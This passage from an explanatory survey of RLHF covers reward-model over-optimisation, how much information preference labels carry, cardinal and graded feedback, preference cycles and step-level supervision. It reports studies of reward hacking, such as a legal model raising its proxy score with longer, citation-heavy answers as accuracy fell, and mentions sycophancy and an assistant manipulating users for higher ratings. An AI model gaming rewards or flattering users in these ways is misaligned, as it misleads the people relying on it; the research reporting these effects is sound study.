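A reward model is still an approximation, and a policy that optimises it hard enough can raise its score while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of runs they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised policies against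 the proxies, and then scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, and $\beta$ here is not the KL coefficient. For example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, reinforcement learning reaches its best gold score of 1.36 at a divergence of about 7 nats. The score falls back to its starting value of zero by about 55 nats.

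Larger proxy reward models and more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Random error alone wouldn't make the gold score fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would raise the gold score less than the proxy score, but the gold score would keep rising. A fall means that the proxy's errors are concentrated among the answers that optimisation favours.

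*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a proxy that adds a constant to every true score. The proxy's scores are all wrong, but they put answers in the correct order, so choosing the best of many samples does no harm. The paper also reports work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among samples, in which true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

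Overoptimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, another supervised preference loss. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. Models with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models deteriorated most, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated.

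Ordinary training statistics were little help in predicting the decline in quality. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the model's summaries were. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but didn't remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, the achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

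$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the reference policy brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra labels raise this limit very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6 and the achievable improvement by only about 25%. The rule closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. These experiments optimised by best-of-$n$ or by directly reweighting the policy's answers, without reinforcement learning.

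Their upper limit applies to any method that learns only from the labels, so in their model the limit is the same for DPO and RLHF. But the proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real networks do generalise from one answer to another, which this theory leaves out. The advantages that Swamy, Shi and Razin describe all depend on how well networks do this.

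A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO against a proxy reward. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, and the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

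Developers can also retrain the reward model on new human judgements as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that this slows over-optimisation, but that each further round helps less.

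## What a choice between two answers does not say

Collecting new human judgements slows over-optimisation, but each one is usually another choice between two answers. The choice doesn't show how much better the preferred answer is, which part of it is better, or why the person chose it. These gaps affect both PPO and DPO, because a reward model's scores can't supply information missing from the labels. A pretrained model may treat a wrong dose of medicine as more serious than a clumsy sentence, but that comes from its pretraining text, not from the people whose preferences it is supposed to learn.

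### How much information a label contains

A label with two possible values contains at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, as Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) note in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*. Mistakes reduce this amount. Suppose one answer in each pair is really better, each is equally likely to be the better one, and an annotator picks it with probability $q$. The label then contains this many bits:

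$$1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

If two annotators are each right with probability $q$ and make mistakes independently, they agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Annotators who are right 84% of the time therefore agree 73% of the time, and each of their labels provides about 0.37 bits of information.

| Annotator is right | Two annotators agree | Bits per label | Where researchers found similar agreement |
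|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 65% | 0.22 | Reddit summaries: hardest comparisons, least skilled labelers |
| 84% | 73% | 0.37 | InstructGPT: contractors who labelled the training data |
| 87% | 77% | 0.44 | InstructGPT: a separate group of contractors |
| 92% | 85% | 0.60 | Reddit summaries: easiest comparisons, most skilled labelers |

The InstructGPT rows match the 72.6% and 77.3% that Ouyang and colleagues reported, and the other two match the range in Stiennon and colleagues' data. The assumption that labelers make mistakes independently also holds fairly well. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority view of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% that independent mistakes would have produced.

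If the two answers have 200 tokens each, 0.37 bits is about a thousandth of a bit per token, so the label can't show which sentence made the difference. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article on fine-tuning, similarly estimates that supervised learning on a demonstration provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy gradient gets about one bit from each scored answer. But much of the information in a demonstration is about wording, such as whether the writer says "autumn" or "fall", so a bit from a preference may be worth more than a bit from a demonstration. DPO has no advantage over a policy gradient in this comparison, because it also gets at most one bit from each label.

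A ranking contains more information than a single choice, but less than its number of pairs suggests. Nine answers form 36 pairs but can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so a ranking contains at most 18.5 bits rather than 36. Even if all of InstructGPT's 33,000 or so rankings had covered nine answers without a mistake, they would have contained about 76 kilobytes of information. This was enough to change the model's behaviour a great deal, presumably because the model had already learned most of what a good answer needs during pretraining.

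Choosing pairs carefully can make each label more informative. If a reward model can already predict a choice with 95% confidence, the label adds at most 0.29 bits. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that randomly chosen pairs often produce redundant labels, and that choosing pairs by expected information gain achieved better results with substantially fewer labels.

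### Why the strength of a preference matters

Ordinal feedback shows only which answer is better, and cardinal feedback also shows by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that uses only ordinal feedback can always select the best available model. In their example, a developer has to choose between two models. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and model B has better style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Now imagine a second developer with different priorities:

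| Prompt | Better model | Value to the first developer | Value to the second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 | 0.3 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first developer should choose A, since 100 is more than 0.4. The second should choose B, since 0.4 is more than 0.3. But both developers would label the three pairs identically, so an algorithm that receives only the labels has to select the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. This proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm works, so it covers PPO, DPO and any future method.

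The theorem matters only when there is a trade-off. If one available model were best on all three prompts, ordinal labels would be enough to identify it. But real training involves trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation pairs through a DPO run, the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it began, although the average loss fell. A developer can supply the missing priorities, such as by giving medical prompts more weight in training, but then the information comes from the developer and not from the labels.

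The strength of a preference can matter within a single prompt too. Suppose a right answer to a factual question earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. People who think a wrong answer should lose 1 point and people who think it should lose 9 would both rank a right answer first, "I don't know" second and a wrong answer last. But the first group wants a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, and the second only when it is more than 90% confident. Schulman raised a similar concern in his 2023 lecture. According to The Decoder's summary, a reward model based on rankings doesn't effectively signal how much better or more correct an answer is, which a model needs in order to learn when to express uncertainty.

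### Whether choice frequencies reveal strength

The Bradley-Terry model avoids the theorem's conclusion by treating each person's choice as partly random rather than fixed. If choices do vary this way, their frequencies contain information about how strong preferences are, because people choose the better answer more often when the reward gap is wider.

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between two answers' scores from how often people choose each answer. This works badly for large gaps, where nearly everyone agrees. At a gap of 10, one person in 22,000 would choose the worse answer, so even thousands of labels on that pair couldn't distinguish a gap of 10 from one of 100. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the model would treat the two improvements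 as equally important.

Real datasets usually have one label per pair, but a reward model can combine labels from many similar pairs. The argument that such datasets make it impossible to recover how often people prefer one answer to the other is therefore too strong. Combining labels only helps, though, if the model's assumption about what those frequencies mean is correct.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a reason to doubt that they do. People may split evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because a large difference is hard to notice. Xing represents this, apart from default habits, by multiplying the reward gap by a number for attention:

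$$\log\frac{P(\text{A preferred to B})}{P(\text{B preferred to A})}=\text{attention}\times(\text{A's true reward}-\text{B's true reward})$$

If attention is zero, the labels are random and contain no information about reward, however many people provide them. If attention falls by a factor of ten, identifying the better answer takes roughly a hundred times as many labels. This is a problem for methods that select pairs with uncertain results, because those may be the pairs that people can't judge.

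Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. Suppose 100 people compare each pair:

| Comparison | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes ranks B above A, even though A is better. When each pair has the same number of votes, the model ranks answers by total wins, and B has 128 to A's 120. B wins more votes against C than A does because C's faults are obvious next to B and hard to notice next to A. These extra votes raise B's score even though they don't reflect higher quality. More votes in the same proportions would make the scores more certain without changing the ranking.

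### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to have a labeler choose the better answer and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists have long used such questions to measure how much people value things. Unlike scores out of five, amounts of money can naturally be compared as ratios, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1.

The researchers collected more than 25,000 of these judgements on pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Labelers said anecdotally that they spent 6–10% longer on each pair when they had to state an amount. Some of the results look sensible. One labeler gave a value of 6.34 to an improvement on an answer that was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, and another gave 0.13 to a slightly more formal definition of the nuclear family.

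To train on these amounts, they changed the DPO loss to a squared error, where $w$ is the stated value after rescaling:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}}=\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-w\big)^2$$

IPO pulls every gap between implicit rewards towards the same target. Cardinal DPO (CDPO) sets a different target for each pair, based on how much better one answer is than the other, so important improvements affect the policy more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training a reward model on these differences and then optimising against it would find the best available model if the differences were accurate and covered every pair of answers. They tested the idea in three experiments.

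The first experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to say which model they preferred overall. CDPO and DPO each produced a mixture of the two models from labels on individual prompts. CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83%. In the 48 cases where their results differed, CDPO gave more weight to the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO 33%. This is the most direct support for the theorem, but the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising. Labelers also put a value on each improvement before choosing a model, which might have encouraged them to choose by adding up their own figures.

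In the second experiment, a reward model took the place of people. DPO learned which of two answers scored higher, and CDPO learned the exact difference. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the simulated values had no noise, and real people would provide much rougher ones. The policies were also judged on the same kind of scores that CDPO had learned from.

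The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer ranked first | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO did slightly better than DPO on the important pairs without getting more pairs right overall. The Arena-Hard gain is 55% in relative terms but only 2.1 percentage points. A more serious weakness is that DPO ranked held-out pairs hardly better than chance, so the baseline had learned very little. The results also depended heavily on $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of the pairs correctly and DPO 50%, but at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly.

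The labels came from only five people, with one label for each training pair, and agreement on a small shared set was about 67%. The amounts were hypothetical, and some labelers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic distribution for repeated choices on the same pair, but it allows any spread of values across different pairs. The spread of amounts therefore doesn't contradict the model, although Whitfill and Slocum claim that it does.

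### Graded choices

A cheaper way to record strength is to ask annotators whether the answer they prefer is slightly better, better or significantly better. Three grades for each answer and a tie make seven possible labels, so a label can contain up to 2.8 bits instead of one. Developers have used such grades for several years. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, and the HelpSteer2 paper gave stronger preferences more weight in the loss. In both cases, people had to choose the gaps or weights by hand.

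In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn these numbers from the data. Their model divides the possible reward gaps into seven ranges, one for each label, and learns the boundaries together with the rewards. For example, if the boundary for "significantly better" is 3 and two answers have a reward gap of 2, the model predicts that 27% of annotators will choose that label.

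A Llama 3.1 8B reward model trained this way made 282 errors on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model made 433. Its errors were also smaller on average, though the two models' scores may not share a scale. The results were less consistent against other methods that also used the grades, with the main version of the new method having the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons across three base models, two datasets and two tests. On new pairs, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time.

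Asking labelers to grade how much better one answer is doesn't fully answer Whitfill and Slocum's objection. A labeler may choose "significantly better" both for an answer that corrects an overdose and for a much better poem, because the scale has no higher label for the overdose correction.

### One choice, several possible reasons

Suppose a user writes, "Leaves turn red because of the cold, right?" One answer is long, has headings, agrees with the user and mentions that trees make a red pigment. The other is short and plain, and says that cold isn't the main cause. If a person picks the long answer, that label is consistent with a reward for length, formatting, agreement or the fact about pigment. A policy trained on the label could learn to favor any of these, and which one it learns would affect how it answers the next time a user is wrong.

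More labels help to show why people prefer an answer only if the possible reasons conflict in some pairs. If the longer answer is also the more accurate one in 90% of pairs, only the other 10% help to show whether people prefer length or accuracy. The number of labels needed also grows with the number of possible reasons. Identifying which 10 features out of 1,000 affect people's choices takes about 78 bits, or at least 210 labels at 0.37 bits each, and learning how much each feature counts takes more.

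Some confounded reasons for a choice cannot be detected statistically. Xing shows that if people consistently favour a familiar format or a concise answer, regardless of its content, a Bradley-Terry model can fit their choices perfectly. Suppose an accurate answer would score 0.5 higher than an inaccurate one on content alone, but the inaccurate answer's format adds 1 to its score. The inaccurate answer then leads by 0.5, and 62% of people choose it. Developers can correct for length or collect pairs of equal length only if they already suspect that length affects people's choices.

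Whitfill and Slocum cite several studies in which preference-based measures rewarded longer answers, polished style or sycophancy (flattery and agreement with the user), sometimes even when factual errors went uncorrected. Their own data suggests that DPO learns style more readily than substance. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet sort held-out pairs by whether the preferred answer was better mainly in content or in presentation. The DPO model favoured the preferred answer in 66.7% of the stylistic pairs but only 44.8% of the substantive ones, while the CDPO model did so in 55.6% and 47.2%. The stylistic figures match 6 and 5 correct out of 9, so that sample may have been tiny.

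### When people disagree

The calculation of 0.37 bits assumed that one answer is really better and that disagreement is a mistake. Often people just want different things. Suppose three equally large groups rank three explanations of red leaves:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | short | thorough | funny |
| Students | thorough | funny | short |
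| Parents | funny | short | thorough |

Each group is consistent, but two thirds of people prefer the short explanation to the thorough one, two thirds prefer the thorough one to the funny one, and two thirds prefer the funny one to the short one. This is called a Condorcet cycle. No single reward can fit it, because the short explanation would need a higher reward than itself. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the preference gaps around any loop of answers must add up to zero. Here each gap is $\log 2$, so they add up to 2.08.

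DPO has the same problem, because its implicit reward also gives each answer one number. The preferences that either method learns therefore depend on which pairs the developer collected, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out for RLHF. If the dataset has no comparisons between the short and funny explanations, the other two results imply that 80% of people prefer the short one to the funny one, when only 33% do.

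Pairwise labels can also hide groups with different preferences. If half the population ranks three answers in one order and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone chose at random. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying such groups requires rankings of three or more answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings, but their loss function split them into pairs.

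Cycles seem to occur in practice, though their effect may be small. Xing analysed about 15,000 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in preferences, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise ($p=0.008$). Using a single score for each model lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise. But these votes compare whole models across many prompts, so they don't show how often cycles occur among answers to the same prompt. Combining prompts and voters can also create cycles by itself, so Xing doesn't take the result as proof that limited attention causes them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) expects cycles mainly among near ties, in subjective tasks and where groups of annotators have conflicting preferences.

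Some researchers have replaced the single reward with preference models that score pairs of answers and can therefore represent a cycle, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes. Nash learning from human feedback uses a preference model as the payoff in a game between two policies and trains towards the equilibrium, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. For the three explanations, the equilibrium is to write each a third of the time, and no other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against that one. This avoids an arbitrary ranking, but a commuter will still get the funny explanation a third of the time. It also doesn't show how strong each preference is, because the labels still record only which answer was chosen.

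### Judging an outcome or the decisions behind it

In tasks with many steps, it can be unclear whether a person is judging the result or the agent's actions. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded only for reaching a goal. In one short clip the agent moves towards the goal and in another it moves away, but it doesn't reach the goal in either. The total reward is zero in both, so a model based on total reward predicts that people will have no preference, though most people would surely prefer the first.

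Hejna and colleagues instead assume that people judge by regret, or how much worse each action is than the best available one. They measure this by the action's advantage under the best policy, written $A^*$. In a setting that also rewards randomness, this advantage has a simple relation to the best policy:

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $\alpha$ sets the weight on randomness. As in DPO, the policy's log-probabilities can therefore replace the unknown quantity in the preference model, so training becomes supervised learning. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter as many parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it did better on five of six tasks.

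In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue that this interpretation is still incomplete, because it evaluates each action as if the best policy would take over afterwards. Suppose a weak policy does better through state 2, where it earns 10 points, while the best policy does better through state 1, where it earns 20. The resulting preferences conflict. A learner that doesn't know which policy produced which clip may attribute the conflict to chance in the environment and learn incorrectly from it. Cho and colleagues therefore label each clip with the policy that produced it and compare what that policy would achieve with what the best policy could achieve.

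This matters less for a single chat answer than for an agent, because adding tokens to a text involves no luck. One research agent may guess the right answer without checking, while another searches sensibly but finds that the page it needs is offline. If a person prefers the first agent's result, a model trained on that label could learn to guess. Both papers replace the policy gradient with training directly on preferences, but this doesn't determine how to interpret the labels.

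### The case for comparisons, and for adding ratings

Comparisons are still the usual choice, for good reasons. They are quick to collect, especially when people rank several answers at once. They also don't need a shared scale: a strict rater's 6 out of 10 may mean the same as a generous rater's 8, but both raters can pick the same answer. And where the Bradley-Terry model holds and the gaps aren't too large, enough choices reveal the strength of a preference. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) report in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published studies of the question favour comparisons over ratings, and that they know of only one that argues the opposite.

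A rater has to consider only one answer at a time, and often one click is enough. Ratings can also show that both answers are bad, which a comparison can't. If A and B both contain a dangerous error, a person will still pick one, and training will make it more likely relative to the other. This may partly explain why removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe made Xu and colleagues' DPO models safer.

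People may also agree more when judging a single answer than when comparing two. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), two annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and 72% of the time on which of two answers was better, with some ties counted as half an agreement. The sample had only 119 examples, and accepting an answer is often an easier decision. If each annotator independently accepted 80% of answers at random, they would agree 68% of the time.

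The main weakness of ratings is that they bunch together at the top of the scale. If fifty answers all get 10 out of 10, we can't tell from the ratings which is best. Fageot and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of feedback. Their model, SCoRa, gives every item a hidden score and treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary reference item, whose score it also learns. A good rating means the item beat the reference, so ratings and comparisons are on the same scale.

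With a fixed budget, combining ratings and comparisons was more accurate than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most. Ratings were a low-effort way to find the promising items, and most of the remaining budget went to comparing those items with each other. A similar approach could suit language models, since rejection sampling and best-of-$n$ both depend on picking the best of many good answers. But Fageot and colleagues used synthetic data with known scores, and the advantage depends on how much more effort a comparison takes than a rating. For long answers, where most of the work is reading, a comparison might take about twice as much.

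## Feedback on the parts of an answer

Comparisons and ratings both judge a whole answer, so they leave open which part of it was good or bad. Suppose a model explains red leaves in four sentences:

1. Green chlorophyll breaks down in autumn.
2. Many trees then make a red pigment.
3. The pigment is rust from iron in the sap.
4. Sunny days and cool nights deepen the colour.

Suppose an answer has four sentences and the third is false. A reader may give the answer a low score because of that sentence alone, but the score applies to all four. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an answer led to its score.

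Suppose a judge adds a point for each true sentence and subtracts one for each false sentence, so an answer with three true sentences and one false one scores 2. If the policy's four-sentence answers score 3 on average, a policy gradient that uses only the final score makes every sentence in this answer less likely, including the true ones, because the total is one point below average. If the judge scores each sentence separately, training can compare each score with the average of 0.75 per sentence, making the true sentences more likely and the false one less likely.

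| Sentence | Judge's score | Push from one final score | Push from a score after each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | +1 | −1 | +0.25 |
| 2 (true) | +1 | −1 | +0.25 |
| 3 (false) | −1 | −1 | −1.75 |
| 4 (true) | +1 | −1 | +0.25 |

The single score is correct on average. The first sentence will also appear in answers with no mistakes, and over many samples those answers will raise its probability more than this one lowers it. But learning this takes more samples, and longer answers add more noise.

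PPO's value model could in principle do the same sorting without sentence scores. It should predict a final score of 3.5 after two true sentences and 1.75 after the false one. That drop is the −1.75 in the table. But the value model would have to learn to recognise false sentences from final scores alone. In practice PPO also assigns part of the penalty for a bad sentence to the sentences before it, since they may have led to it.

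### Fine-Grained RLHF

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) brought scores for parts of an answer into RLHF. They called the method Fine-Grained RLHF and tested it on two tasks.

The first was to make GPT-2 Large write less toxic text after prompts that tend to provoke it. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, supplied the reward. In the ordinary version, it scored the finished text. In the fine-grained version, it scored the text after every sentence, and each sentence's reward was the change:

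$$r_j=\text{toxicity before sentence } j-\text{toxicity after sentence } j$$

If a sentence raises the toxicity score from 0.1 to 0.7, its reward is −0.6. Over a whole text, these rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so the total differs from that of the ordinary version only by a constant. The two versions otherwise differ only in when the reward arrives, which makes this a fairly clean test of credit assignment.

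Wu and colleagues found that rewarding each sentence reduced toxicity considerably more than giving one reward at the end. They took the most toxic of four samples for each prompt and averaged the scores over prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one final reward, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The sentence rewards also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps and did less damage to fluency. However, the texts were short, at most 48 tokens, and the toxicity scores came from the same classifier that supplied the rewards.

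The second task used new human feedback. A small model, T5-large, had to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers, then had annotators mark three kinds of error in its answers to other questions:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which they judged by sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons);
- facts that the passages contradict or don't support, which they judged by sentence;
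- missing information, which they judged for the whole answer.

Annotators didn't check a span for factual errors if they had already marked it as irrelevant. About three quarters of the marked spans were marked as irrelevant, and three quarters of the answers were missing information.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gives +1 to a sub-sentence it classifies as free of error and −1 otherwise, and the factual model scores sentences similarly. The completeness model gives the whole answer one score and learns from pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers built those pairs from the annotators' corrections, which identified the parts of the passages a full answer should use.

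Each score goes to the last token of the segment it judges, so the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t=\sum_k w_k\,R_k(\text{segment ending at }t)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The sum includes only the reward models that have a segment ending at that token. PPO then runs as usual. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Ignoring the KL term, each true sentence in the leaf answer would receive a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the false one would receive 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The last token would also receive 0.3 times the completeness score.

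The choice of weights strongly affects the answers. With these values, a true but irrelevant sentence still gets a reward of −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. When Wu and colleagues cut the relevance weight to 0.2, answers became 11% longer and scored higher for facts and completeness. When they raised it to 0.4, answers became 24% shorter and scored lower on both. Removing the relevance model made answers 76% longer, because the policy copied from the passages. Removing the factual model produced direct answers with many invented facts. Developers can use the weights to adjust a model's style, but they have to choose the values themselves, and the annotators' marks don't show how many irrelevant clauses are as bad as one false claim.

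The same annotators also chose between pairs of answers, and Wu and colleagues ran ordinary RLHF on those choices for comparison. The table gives the scores that the fine-grained reward models assigned to answers to the test questions.

| Training | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| SFT, then preference RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
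| SFT, then Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

These scores favour the policy that trained on them, but human judges found the same pattern on 200 questions. Fine-Grained RLHF made fewer factual and relevance errors than preference RLHF, and its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The judges preferred its answer overall in 30.5% of cases and preference RLHF's in 24.5%, with 45% ties. This difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance.

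The question-answering result also has several possible causes. The fine-grained version used different human feedback, three separate scores and earlier rewards. Its competitor also had a poor reward model, which predicted only 57.2% of held-out choices correctly. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of its pairs correctly, which may be because judging one quality at a time is easier to learn.

### Annotation time and disagreement over boundaries

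Marking the errors in one answer took Wu's workers about six minutes and cost about $1.65. Comparing four answers to a question, which form six pairs, took about as long and cost about as much, so the equal cost per question is a little misleading. Writing an answer from scratch takes about fifteen minutes.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Annotators took 419 seconds to read two long answers about a document and choose the better one. When they also highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked reasons for each highlight, they took 455 seconds, or 9% longer. They ticked about 40 boxes per pair, so they presumably did much of the marking while they were still deciding. Marking spans would add proportionally more time to a quicker task, such as comparing two short answers at a glance.

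Agreement on exact spans was low or negligible in both projects. One annotator might highlight "rust", another "rust from iron" and a third the whole sentence. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by asking only whether a segment contained an error. Two workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance, 92% of sentences for facts and 85% of answers for completeness. Chance alone would produce 62.5% agreement on completeness, since about three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

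CH-Wang and colleagues argue that low agreement on spans doesn't mean people disagree, because annotators weren't asked to mark everything and one might well endorse another's highlights. This is plausible, but it makes training harder, since an unmarked sentence may be good or may just have been overlooked. A reward model that treats every unmarked segment as correct, as Wu's relevance model does, also learns from what annotators overlooked.

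### Supervising the steps of a solution

Most work on local feedback since 2022 has been about reasoning problems, which divide naturally into steps. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school maths with a 70-billion-parameter model. For outcome supervision, they repeatedly sampled solutions, kept those with the right final answer and fine-tuned on them. For process supervision, they ran SFT on human-written solutions, so the feedback on steps in this first comparison came from examples of good steps. They also trained two reward models to choose among 96 sampled solutions, one using whether the final answer was right and the other using people's labels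 of the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT, outcome reward model chooses | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT, step reward model chooses | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Final answers were about equally accurate with either kind of supervision, but the outcome-trained model more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. One of its solutions stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct total. The reasoning figures are rough, since the 19.8% rate of faulty reasoning could range from 8% if both raters had to object to 32% if one objection was enough.

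The outcome reward model did nearly as well as the step model because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is simpler than computing the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other domains a bad step can help, as when an assistant manipulates a user into giving a higher rating.

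*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. These labels add information to a verdict on the whole solution only when the solution is incorrect. They then also show where the first mistake is, which is worth up to 3.3 bits in a solution with ten steps.

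The step reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On 234 newer exam questions it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The outcome model had trained on about ten times as many solutions, so the two models' training data weren't closely matched. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large step model, instead of people, to label the same solutions by step and by outcome, and trained smaller models on those labels. Step labels worked better at every dataset size, even when the outcome labels also came from the large model and so didn't reward correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

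Labelling mainly wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling at random. But Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to pick the best of many solutions, not to train the policy. Ivison and colleagues later found that a better reward model doesn't always produce a better policy.

### Step scores since 2023

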